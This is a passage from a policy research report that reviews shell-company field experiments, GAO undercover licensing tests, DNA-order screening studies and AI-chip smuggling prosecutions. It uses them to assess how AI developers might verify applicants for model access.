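These changes may reflect a different set of providers. The researchers searched more thoroughly the second time, which may have brought in firms that never serve foreigners. Some of the original providers had closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers, and new ones had opened. Findley and colleagues say it is very hard to tell how much of the change in results comes from the change in providers. The coding also didn't count public registers of company owners in a country's favor. These registers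 spread during the decade but didn't require proof of identity. The second round therefore gives little reason to think checks improved, and only weak evidence that they got worse.

### Did suspicious customers do worse?

Zimmerman gives the first round's results for each version of the email in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. The table covers the international sample, which included only a few American firms. All figures after the second column are percentages of approaches.

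| Email | Approaches | No identification | Some identification | Certified identification | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard customer | 1,118 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Cites FATF rules | 391 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Cites rules and penalties | 383 | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
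| Offers a premium | 381 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

The customer who looked corrupt was as likely as the standard customer to get an offer without identification. The customer who looked like a terrorist financier was less likely to get one, mainly because more providers ignored him. Providers did not ask either of them for certified documents more often than they asked the standard customer, although the risk-based approach calls for this.

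Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015), in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, call it alarming that the risk of corruption lowered compliance. Most of the drop came from providers that didn't reply. Among those that did, 34 per cent asked the standard customer for certified documents and 33 per cent asked the apparently corrupt one. The comparison among those that replied is less reliable than the one across all providers, because the wording of the email also affected who replied. But it suggests that suspicion led some providers not to reply and barely changed how the rest behaved.

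Reminding providers of international law made no significant difference, so ignorance was not the whole explanation, although about 70 per cent of providers in a later survey did not know the international standards. In the separate American sample, fewer providers made offers without identification when the email mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the national tax authority (7.6 per cent, against 11.1 per cent for the standard email). Again, more providers did not reply, and hardly any asked for certified documents.

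Findley and colleagues tested whether offering to pay a premium would buy secrecy. Demands for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent, which they present as evidence that the premium encouraged providers to break the rules. But offers to set up an untraceable company without identification also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 per cent. Some providers may have taken the premium as a warning sign, while others may have settled for weaker documents. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that a rich adversary can pay to get past the check.

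The odds rule from the theory section gives a test for pool-wide adverse selection. Suppose the risky profiles stand for adversaries and the standard customer for legitimate users. Screening makes the pool worse if the adversaries' pass rate divided by the legitimate users' pass rate is above 1. If passing means getting a company without identification, this ratio is 1.02 for the corruption profile, which is too close to 1 to show adverse selection, and 0.62 for the terrorism profile. If passing means getting an offer on any terms, the ratios are 0.86 and 0.72. Providers therefore left the mix of customers roughly as it was or improved it somewhat.

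Those ratios hold only if the adversary looks suspicious. The emails carried crude warning signs, but a well-funded group would take care to appear ordinary, while an honest consultant from Uzbekistan can't change his nationality. If the standard customer stands for the disguised adversary and the corruption profile for the honest foreigner, the adversary gets an offer on some terms in 44 per cent of approaches and the foreigner in 38 per cent. That mild reversal is only suggestive, because the researchers wrote the corruption emails to arouse suspicion, and many honest consultants would have made a better impression.

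The experiments also stopped at the offer, without buying a company. Allred and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Sharman pursued 45 providers to the final step and bought companies from three of them. None changed its document requirements along the way. According to Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, a journalist later completed two purchases, one from a firm in Belize that checked the buyer's identity and one from a firm in Delaware that did not. An offer to form a company without identification therefore seems to reliably predict what the provider will do.

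The replies that asked for documents are harder to interpret. The fictitious consultants never had to produce a passport, so the experiments didn't show how closely providers would have examined one. The researchers also didn't include an honest customer who lacked the right papers. The results therefore measure how often providers ask for proof, but not how well they judge it or whom the requirement excludes.

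### Real companies at the world's banks

Banks have more reason than company agents to be careful, since regulators have fined some banks billions of dollars for handling illicit money. In *Banking bad?* (*American Journal of Political Science*), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether banks treat risky companies differently.

According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, the researchers set out to form a dozen real companies in places with different reputations. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption, and Pakistan represented terrorist financing. The other locations were Britain, Delaware and California. One company in Pakistan was still awaiting registration after two years, which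 the emails disclosed. The researchers also used a Pakistani trust.

According to *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, each email asked about opening an account that could send and receive international transfers and about the documents the bank would require. The company's stated revenue was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Some emails added a sentence about the rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some said the owner would not disclose his identity.

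Unlike the invented consultants of the first experiment, the senders used their own names and gave true information, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. The design paper, *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020), explains that the researchers also dropped another test of bribery, the offer of a premium, because some countries' banking laws forbid it.

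The researchers sent 15,563 approaches to about 5,000 banks and received 3,532 replies, a response rate of 22.7 per cent. Most of the non-replies probably had nothing to do with risk. About 75 per cent of the banks had also not answered an earlier, harmless inquiry. The researchers then telephoned 95 of the banks that had not replied, and more than three-quarters were unreachable.

The abstract published with *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward" and the effects as small. The 2021 draft used stronger language, calling banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". In that draft, Australian and New Zealand companies received more replies than companies from every other location, including Britain and the United States. Banks also asked companies from tax havens for the owner's identification less often, the opposite of what the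 rules require. For companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, the lower response rate was the only significant difference.

Links to Pakistan and an explicit demand for secrecy had clearer effects. Each made banks more likely to refuse and reduced offers both with and without identification. Stated revenue had no significant effect, even though the largest figure was sixty times the smallest.

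Before seeing the results, 116 scholars of international political economy predicted how banks would respond to each kind of email. On average, they forecast more and larger effects than the experiment found.

### Accept or refuse

The results for Pakistan and for secrecy suggest that banks turned the riskiest customers away without investigating them further. Refusals rose and the share of replies demanding the owner's identification fell, whereas banks following the risk-based approach would have asked these customers for more proof. Findley and colleagues infer that banks decide whether to accept a customer and then apply much the same checks to everyone they accept.

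The coding may have hidden some extra scrutiny. A reply counted as compliant once the bank asked for the owner's identification, so a bank that also asked for audited accounts or evidence of where the money came from counted the same as one that asked only for a passport. The experiment shows that banks did not ask for the owner's identification more often when risk was high, but it is less informative about how much else they asked for.

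Suppose an AI developer accepted or refused applicants outright. Refusing everyone with a warning sign would stop careless adversaries, but it would also exclude honest applicants who share the sign, such as researchers from a country with a bad reputation. An adversary with a clean-looking company would face only the ordinary check. Further investigation could distinguish honest outsiders from disguised adversaries, but banks seem to have skipped it.

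The researchers attribute the pattern to organisational routines, which they call "scripts". Large banks write manuals and checklists so that every employee handles new customers the same way. A judgment about an unusual combination of country, business and wish for secrecy is harder to put on a checklist than a passport. The head of the FATF similarly complained in 2021 that most firms take a "tick-box approach". If this explanation is right, the tiers of an AI verification programme could have the same weakness, because a fixed list of documents for each tier is also a routine.

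The banks' indifference to revenue gives the explanation some support. If they were knowingly taking risks for profit, they should have responded more favorably to the company claiming $30 million in revenue than to the one claiming $500,000. But anyone can claim high revenue in an email, so a bank could sensibly ignore the figure until it saw the company's accounts.

Evidence from company agents counts against the explanation that firms overlook risk because they follow routines. The researchers sent the same kind of request to about 7,000 agents, most of them far smaller than a bank and some of them a single person. They reasoned that such firms depend less on manuals and so should respond more to risk, but the agents responded even less than the banks did. This fits a rival explanation in the draft, that lightly regulated firms ignore risk because they are unlikely to suffer for it.

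The routines account can also be made to fit different results. In the 2020 design paper, the researchers used it to predict that banks would refuse companies from corrupt countries more often than others, and that reminders about the rules would make little difference. The second prediction held up well and the first did not, yet the researchers later treated the banks' indifference to most countries as support for the same account. In the published version, they claim only "suggestive support" for it, about as much as the evidence allows.

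About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's real owner, so the person writing on the company's behalf could have satisfied the request with their own. The FATF–Egmont cases showed that many disguised companies have a nominee, someone who lends their name as director or shareholder. Even a flawless passport check on a nominee does not reveal who controls the company.

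More steps separate an email inquiry from the final decision at a bank than at a company agent. The bank employee who answers may send a standard list of requirements and leave colleagues to assess the risk once the documents arrive. Banks that seemed indifferent at first might therefore have rejected some of these companies later. The researchers planned to open accounts, move money between them and send an experienced investigator to seven financial centres, but the published findings come from the emails. Because the researchers told banks the truth, they could not test whether a reviewer would recognise a false story. Government investigators have tested this by submitting full applications in the names of companies they invented.

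## Covert tests: investigators seeking dangerous materials under false company names

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. In four tests published between 2007 and 2022, its undercover investigators tried to obtain radioactive material or military equipment in the names of companies they had invented. Unlike Findley and his colleagues, they submitted complete applications and in some cases followed a purchase through to delivery.

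### One application, two regulators

American businesses use small radioactive sources, sealed inside devices, to treat cancer, inspect welds and take measurements on building sites. A terrorist could use the same material in a "dirty bomb", which scatters it with conventional explosives. Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its licensing role. GAO said in 2003 that the NRC should verify what applicants planned to do before they could buy anything, and the NRC issued new guidance to examiners in late 2006.

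*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how GAO tested the new guidance. Investigators incorporated two companies that existed only on paper. In February 2007 they sent almost identical applications to the NRC and to one of the licensing states, with one investigator posing as company president and another as radiation safety officer.

An NRC examiner telephoned nine days later to ask for corrections. One was a written assurance that the company would bring its devices back to the office before moving them to a new building site. The investigators faxed the assurance, although the company had no office. The process took about four weeks and ended with the NRC issuing a genuine licence. Apart from one training course, the investigators had relied on public information, and they had left their desks only to send and collect mail.

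The NRC had given its examiners 12 criteria for judging whether a new applicant was genuine. The suggested steps included a web search and a call to the state to confirm the company's registration, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them. The call would not have exposed this applicant, because the investigators had registered the company.

The state's examiner also telephoned and said she would inspect the office and storage facilities before granting a licence. Her state had long required such inspections for new licences, along with interviews with the company's managers. The investigators had nothing to show her, so they withdrew.

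The requirement for a visit stopped this application before any visit took place. That is good evidence that compulsory visits deter applicants with no premises, but it doesn't show what an inspector would notice at rented premises. The comparison also rests on one application to each regulator, and GAO chose the two locations because they were close to Washington.

### What an inspector notices

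The NRC suspended its licensing programme when it learned the results. It later directed its own offices and the licensing states to visit every applicant they did not already know. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a test of the new rule. This time the investigators created three companies, leased vacant space for each and applied for licences in three states. They did not try to make the empty premises look like a working business.

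In two cases, officials questioned the applicants closely during the visit and refused the licence. In the third, the official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key aspects of the business, and the company got its licence. All three officials worked under the same policy and saw similar empty rooms, so the result depended on how thoroughly each one checked. The NRC responded with training that emphasised closer scrutiny.

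Two refusals out of three are compatible with almost any underlying refusal rate, from about 9 to 99 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). Combining the two tests helps only a little. The investigators made five applications and obtained two licences. The one application that involved no visit succeeded, and so did one of the four for which officials made or announced a visit. If visits made no difference, the application without a visit would still be among the two successes 40 per cent of the time.

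The case for visits depends more on why the attempts failed. GAO attributes both refusals in 2016 to scrutiny during the visit, and the announcement of a visit led directly to the withdrawal in 2007.

An empty leased unit is also about the cheapest cover an impostor could use, so the tests show only that visits can catch a shell company. GAO did not try using a front company with real operations, which could show an inspector equipment, employees and customers. A state-backed group could afford to run one.

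### Licences that nobody confirmed

A licence protects the public only if sellers verify it with the issuer. After obtaining the NRC licence in 2007, the investigators altered it to remove the limit on quantity. Two suppliers accepted the altered copy and offered to sell them far more than the NRC had approved. A representative of one supplier told the investigators that his company did not confirm licence terms with the NRC.

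In the most recent test, the investigators had no genuine licence. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), they set up shell companies, forged licences and sent copies to two American vendors. Both vendors took payment and shipped the material. The investigators inspected each package on arrival and refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the vendor or the shipper.

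Regulators sort quantities of radioactive material into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. American sellers must confirm the customer's licence with the regulator or through an official database for categories 1 and 2, but may rely on a copy of the licence for category 3. The investigators bought category 3 quantities, which can still cause permanent injury. They did not try to buy more dangerous quantities, so the test provides no direct evidence of how well compulsory confirmation works.

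GAO investigators were ready to buy from a foreign vendor when it contacted the state regulator to ask about their forged licence. No American rule required the vendor to do this, and it stood to lose a sale. The regulator recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI, and GAO abandoned the purchase. This is one case, but the purchase clearly failed because the vendor checked the licence with the regulator.

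Asking the issuer establishes whether a document is authentic, and an honest customer faces little more than a short wait. But it can't correct a bad decision by the issuer. The invented companies that obtained genuine licences in 2007 and 2016 would have passed this check, as long as they bought no more than their licences allowed. An AI developer that accepts an accreditation as evidence of honest security work can likewise trust a copy or ask the body that issued it. In both cases, the developer also depends on how carefully that body vets its members.

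American regulators have been slow to require licence confirmation for category 3 material. Two of GAO's three recommendations from 2016 were still open in March 2026. In those two, GAO called on the NRC to include category 3 material in its national tracking and licensing systems and to make sellers confirm licences with the regulator. GAO closed the third because guidance from 2019 requires regulators to visit all unknown applicants in person. GAO reports that both of its recommendations from 2022 were also open. The NRC had deferred work on security features that would make licences harder to forge, and in March 2024 its commissioners failed to agree on a draft rule to make confirmation compulsory.

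The NRC accepted that sellers should confirm licences, but disagreed with GAO about the urgency. Its officials said in 2022 that they had the power to order telephone checks immediately but lacked a sufficient basis to do so. The NRC considers only prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which a bomb made with category 3 material would be unlikely to cause. GAO also considers economic damage and deaths during evacuation. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million in clean-up and other expenses.

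### Sellers who checked by choice

American law controls the export of sensitive equipment much more tightly than its domestic sale. Domestic sellers have no duty to investigate buyers, but they may be liable if they have reason to know that a buyer plans an illegal export. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) reports that GAO used a bogus front company, a website and rented mailboxes to obtain sensitive equipment from domestic sellers.

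In the 12 cases Kutz describes, the investigators bought items in ten, borrowed military radios in another, and obtained only a price quote in the last because the instrument cost more than $7,500. The seller confirmed that the sale would have gone through. The other items included body armour, a night-vision device, an F-16 engine computer and electronic parts with uses in weapons. The ten purchases cost $14,335 in total. Kutz gives no count of sellers who refused or did not reply, so the cases show that such purchases were possible but not how often an attempt would succeed.

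Many of the sellers made checks that the law did not require. Several asked the buyer to sign a statement of how it would use the item. Others asked for a copy of an identity document or checked that the credit card worked. One noticed that the billing and delivery addresses differed and called the card company, which could confirm only that the card was valid. Another sold night-vision equipment only to the military and the police, but signed up the bogus company as a distributor, which removed the restriction.

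Nicholas Fitton, who ran a one-man surplus equipment business, made the most effort to check the buyer. He told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that he had looked at satellite images of the buyer's addresses, gathered public information on the company and asked a police officer to check the buyer's name for warrants. He also drew out the sale for four months because, in his experience, criminals grow nervous and back out. The warrant check could find nothing because the buyer was a fictitious person. The delay could deter only an impatient buyer, and the investigator waited and received the engine computer.

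Fitton asked Congress to give sellers like him access to an official vetting service, such as the one firearms dealers use. Such a service might expose an invented buyer, but it would be less useful against a real person with a clean record buying for someone else.

Checking the purpose of an order had worked better at PerkinElmer, a manufacturer that also testified. In 2003 its staff received a request for 200 specialised electrical switches, which are used in medicine and in nuclear weapons. The quantity did not fit the stated medical purpose in the destination region, and the export papers were incomplete. The company alerted the authorities, who secured a conviction. GAO's investigators bought a single switch of this kind for delivery within the United States, an order with no such inconsistency. Comparing an order with the buyer's stated business can expose an impostor who is careless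 or orders too much, but it is less likely to expose one who places a small, plausible order.

Kutz told the hearing that signed statements of use don't prevent anything, although prosecutors have used them to prove knowledge and intent. The statements raise the expected penalty described in the theory section.

The investigators also mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transit point for smuggled technology, and no American official inspected the parcels. Enforcement officials said they could not search everything that leaves the United States, so the seller's decision was the last check on this equipment with much chance of working.

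### Orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, which make it to order. A supplier can screen the requested sequence for links to dangerous organisms and can also screen the customer. Outsiders have tested both checks by placing orders. In 2006, *Guardian* journalists had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a residential address, according to *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* from IFP, a Washington think tank.

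In the best-known test, which was much larger, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered DNA of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped it, according to *AI Bioweapons* (Miller, 2026). The result mainly reflects how well the companies screen sequences. Suppliers commonly look closely at a customer only after screening flags the sequence, so if screening misses it, nobody asks whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The 36 shipments are therefore weak evidence of how well a reviewer would have judged the customer.

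In *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership of industry, universities and government, describes a plan to send test orders through suppliers' normal channels in 2024 and 2025, varying both the riskiness of the sequence and the attributes of the customer. The test could show whether suppliers treat a well-presented stranger better than a genuine researcher with thin credentials, the comparison needed to establish a reversal.

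In June 2025, Mackelprang wrote on EBRC's behalf in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* that early results from the stress test would be available soon. EBRC had planned to brief the parties involved using an anonymised report. A year later, IFP's essay *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) referred to three unpublished studies. One was a collaboration between the essay's authors and EBRC, and was apparently the stress test. The essay explains that publication would reveal specific weaknesses and help bad actors tell which suppliers screen their orders.

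According to the essay, the unpublished studies support the conclusion that screening across the industry is inadequate. The MIT test had suggested the same, but critics disputed its methods. The essay's authors work for Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for compulsory screening and funded the stress test. They had better access to the evidence than almost anyone, but readers have to take their summary on trust. The summary also doesn't separate failures to recognise a sequence from failures to judge a customer.

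The essay also argues against judging a check only by whom it stops. It cites LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars carried one, and the essay attributes this to thieves' uncertainty about which cars were protected. Undercover investigators have no reason to fear arrest, so covert tests don't measure deterrence. This is a fair criticism of the MIT and GAO figures as estimates of how many criminals would succeed. It matters less for state-backed groups, whose members may be as safe from prosecution as the investigators were. AI developers also publish their requirements, so applicants know in advance that a check exists.

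Customer screening is also harder to grade than sequence screening. By mid-2025 NIST had developed a set of test sequences, with pass marks that the industry generally supported. Customer screening had no measurable standard, so Mackelprang recommended that suppliers simply declare that they followed good practice. She suggested that they verify a new customer's identity by at least one method, such as confirming an email address or telephone number. A customer who orders a sequence of concern would also have to show a legitimate need for it, for example with publications, grant numbers or the name of a biosafety officer.

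When a new American policy takes full effect in October 2027, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check that customers are legitimate as well as screen the sequences they order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. NIST will write the standards and test suppliers against them, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers.

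### What the checks ask of honest applicants

The checks in GAO's tests place very different burdens on a genuine customer.

| Check | Impostors stopped | Impostors missed | What an honest applicant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a written application | None | NRC application, 2007 | Completed forms, one training course, about four weeks |
| Site visit | State application, 2007; two of three in 2016 | One of three in 2016 | Premises ready for inspection |
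| Seller asks the issuer about a licence | Foreign purchase, 2022 test | None known | A genuine licence and a short wait |
| Seller's voluntary checks | Unknown | 12 cases, 2009 | A signed form, an identity document or a working card |

Site visits suit radioactive material because a genuine user needs somewhere safe to store it. Honest applicants must have suitable premises anyway, while an impostor would have to pay for them specially, so passing the inspection costs impostors more, as Spence's model requires. But a volunteer who repairs free software needs only a computer. If an AI developer insisted on inspecting business premises, that volunteer would have none to show and would probably withdraw, as GAO's paper company did in 2007, while a state-backed group could rent and furnish an office.

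An interview about the applicant's work would transfer better to AI access. The officials who refused licences in 2016 did so after questioning the applicants, and a maintainer working from home can answer detailed questions about a project. A skilled attacker can too, so the interview is more useful against impostors who know little about the field.

Requiring customers to document their legitimacy also favours established institutions. Mackelprang notes that the documents DNA customers can provide vary widely, and that those of foreign customers may be very different. IFP reports that reviewing documents by hand costs a supplier about $14 per customer, though automation may cut this sharply. That is between 7 and 20 per cent of the price of a typical order ($70 to $210), which gives suppliers a reason to prefer repeat customers over a newcomer with one small order.

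Because GAO sent in only impostors, its tests can reveal wrongful approvals but not whether the same officials would have turned away an honest applicant with an unusual workplace or few papers.

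## Prosecutions and trade data: front companies in chip smuggling and sanctions evasion

Unlike GAO's undercover investigators, AI chip smugglers want the goods they buy, so their cases show how real adversaries behave when a seller asks who they are.

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule. Chip sellers therefore have to find out who will use the chips and where, and AI developers have much the same problem with applicants.

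### Four cases and their legal position

Four American prosecutions describe buyers' dealings with sellers in some detail. Indictments and complaints contain only allegations. A guilty plea establishes the facts that the defendant admits but does not prove the charges against any co-defendants.

| Case | Goods | Legal record |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 400 chips allegedly exported, two later shipments stopped | Four people charged, November 2025 |
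| English, Zheng and Kelly | Orders for 750 and 500 servers, neither completed | Three people charged by criminal complaint, March 2026 |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips exported or sought for export | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Supermicro | Servers worth $2.5 billion bought by an alleged front company | One guilty plea, October 2026; one plea of not guilty; one defendant at large |

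The server maker Supermicro is not a defendant in the case named after it. Its contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted four counts, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027, according to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026).

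Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December 2026 by unsealing a new indictment, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It alleges that a Chinese electronics executive acting for a company called Megaspeed conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

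### A dormant company with a genuine registration

Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in Texas in November 2014. It was inactive until October 2024, when he began using it to buy restricted chips, operating from a vacant office with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Hao Global was a shell company, but its registration was real and almost ten years old, so a rule against newly registered companies would not have stopped it.

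Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo. The Wire China reports, from court documents, that he told Lenovo's US compliance team that his first order, worth $10.8 million, was for an American user. He also acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the United States without a government licence. The actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The chips left Lenovo's distribution centre in November 2024 and travelled through Singapore to Hong Kong without difficulty.

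The court documents contain no suggestion that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo says it made a standard domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Lenovo's staff evidently asked who would use the chips, but the person who answered had the most reason to lie. Anyone who visited the customer's address would have found an empty office.

Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user for a second order, worth $55.6 million. BIS agents detained the first instalment in Atlanta in February 2025. The network then moved to warehouses around New York and continued until May, when agents received information about chips stored in New Jersey, sent an undercover officer and seized more than $30 million of equipment. Enforcement at the point of export and an informant therefore did most to stop the network. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million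 of chips reached China, a little under a third of the $160.8 million that Hsu and his company bought or tried to buy.

The best evidence of who was behind Hao Global was in its bank account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, sent Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Hao Global's bank could see both payments, but Lenovo could see only that a Texan customer had paid. Like Lenovo, an AI developer that accepts a subscription payment can't see where the customer got the money.

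Fortune Global was hard to trace. On paper it belonged to one individual, with no ownership link to any larger business. The Wire China found that someone had set up Fortune Global's website with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. A reviewer who relied on the share register would have missed the connection to Shengda, although the clues were public.

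### An estate agency that sold no property

Prosecutors allege that four defendants used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, owned by two of them, to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company never took part in a property transaction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors say that 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that $3.89 million in transfers from China funded the scheme.

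A seller comparing the order with the customer's business would have wondered why Janford, an estate agency, needed hundreds of AI chips. PerkinElmer's staff caught a suspicious order for electrical switches in 2003 by making this kind of comparison. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reports that the indictment describes Brian Raymond, one of Janford's alleged suppliers, as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. But if the charges are true, Raymond had no reason to question the order because he knew where the chips were going.

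The defendants allegedly supplied false paperwork and fake contracts and misled the authorities about the destination. The Justice Department says law enforcement disrupted two further exports, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 newer chips, but does not say what first drew attention to the group. The case is clearer evidence that distributors can be corrupt than that honest ones are easy to fool. AI developers that sell through resellers face the same risk, because they may never check the final customer themselves.

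### Two orders that failed

The case against Tommy Shad English, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly is the only one of the four in which the sellers' checks never failed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that in October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a company in Thailand. He allegedly signed a certificate stating that the servers were not destined for China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

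In January 2024 English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion of the coming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, the seller put the order on hold and refunded the payment because of the chip maker's suspicions. In April English tried to order 500 servers for a second Thai company, again with a signed certificate, but this deal also failed.

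The certificates did not determine whether the orders went through. The first order failed once the chip maker made its own inquiries about the supposed user. GAO's forged licence failed for a similar reason in 2022, when a foreign vendor contacted the regulator.

An anonymous informant had also emailed BIS screenshots of messages about the deal in early 2024. According to CRN, this tip started the investigation. In February 2026, border officers found more messages on Kelly's phone. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported in May that prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

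Nvidia, which CRN identifies as the probable chip maker, said the case shows that its "due diligence process works well". The process did stop these three people, but if the messages are genuine, they put little effort into the deception. Kelly told English that a buyer's representative would want details of his company, its customers and its revenue, and English answered that he was not going to break his back over it and had already faked them. A patient group with a real business in Thailand would have been much harder for the chip maker to catch. English also brought a second order to the same seller within months of the first one collapsing.

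### When the seller's own executives help the buyer

The Supermicro indictment describes a far larger operation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China over about three weeks in spring 2025.

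The manufacturer's approval process required evidence that the buyer was the end user. Prosecutors say Liaw, a director and senior vice-president, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office, helped the buyer's executives prepare false records. Two of the people who allegedly deceived the manufacturer's compliance team therefore worked for the manufacturer and knew what evidence the team would need to see.

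The manufacturer also audited the buyer in August 2025, after the servers had supposedly arrived. Its compliance team counted 2,107 of them, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They say Sun and a broker prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras recorded that work, but the Justice Department does not say what first made investigators suspicious.

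Counting objects in a warehouse doesn't show whether they work or whether anyone is using them. An AI developer can monitor use directly, but it sees only the account that sends a request, and an approved company can pass the results to someone else.

CRN believes that Supermicro was also the seller in the English case. If so, its checks stopped three outsiders in early 2024 but allegedly not its own co-founder over the following months. A developer's approval process could have the same weakness, because an employee who can approve applicants, or who knows how reviewers assess them, could help an adversary more than any number of documents.

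Some Chinese-owned buyers apparently did not need to hide their identity. A CBS News investigation in November 2026 found that American companies with Chinese owners had obtained advanced chips, and that some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Such a buyer can truthfully say that it is an American company, so the seller learns something useful only if it also asks who owns the buyer and what will happen to the chips later.

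### What court cases leave out

Prosecutors can charge only the schemes they discover. To estimate how often smugglers succeed, a researcher would also need to know how many schemes were never discovered and how many smugglers gave up when a seller asked a question. The known cases don't supply either number. Ten cases would imply 20 schemes if investigators find half of them, but 200 if they find one in 20.

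The cases also can't show what share of buyers are fronts, because honest purchases aren't prosecuted. Hao Global paid Lenovo's infrastructure business $53 million over eight months, about 0.3 per cent of the $17.7 billion the business took in during 2025. This gives an idea of how small a share of a seller's revenue one known front can account for, but nobody knows how many other fronts there were.

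Court records probably also underrepresent well-organised smugglers. For example, if 80 schemes were crude and 20 were well organised, and investigators detected a quarter of the crude ones but only one in 20 of the others, there would be 20 cases against crude schemes and one against a well-organised scheme. Someone reading the files would conclude that about 5 per cent of schemes were well organised, when the true figure was 20 per cent. Very large schemes could instead be overrepresented, because they leave more records and attract more attention.

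Informants helped in both the Hao Global and the English cases. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told The Wire China that the informant in the Hao Global case had come forward "out of the goodness of their heart". Schemes that involve many outsiders, such as warehouse workers and couriers, are more exposed to informants than a small, disciplined team. An adversary who wants access to an AI model may need only a few people and no warehouse, so informants will probably expose fewer such adversaries.

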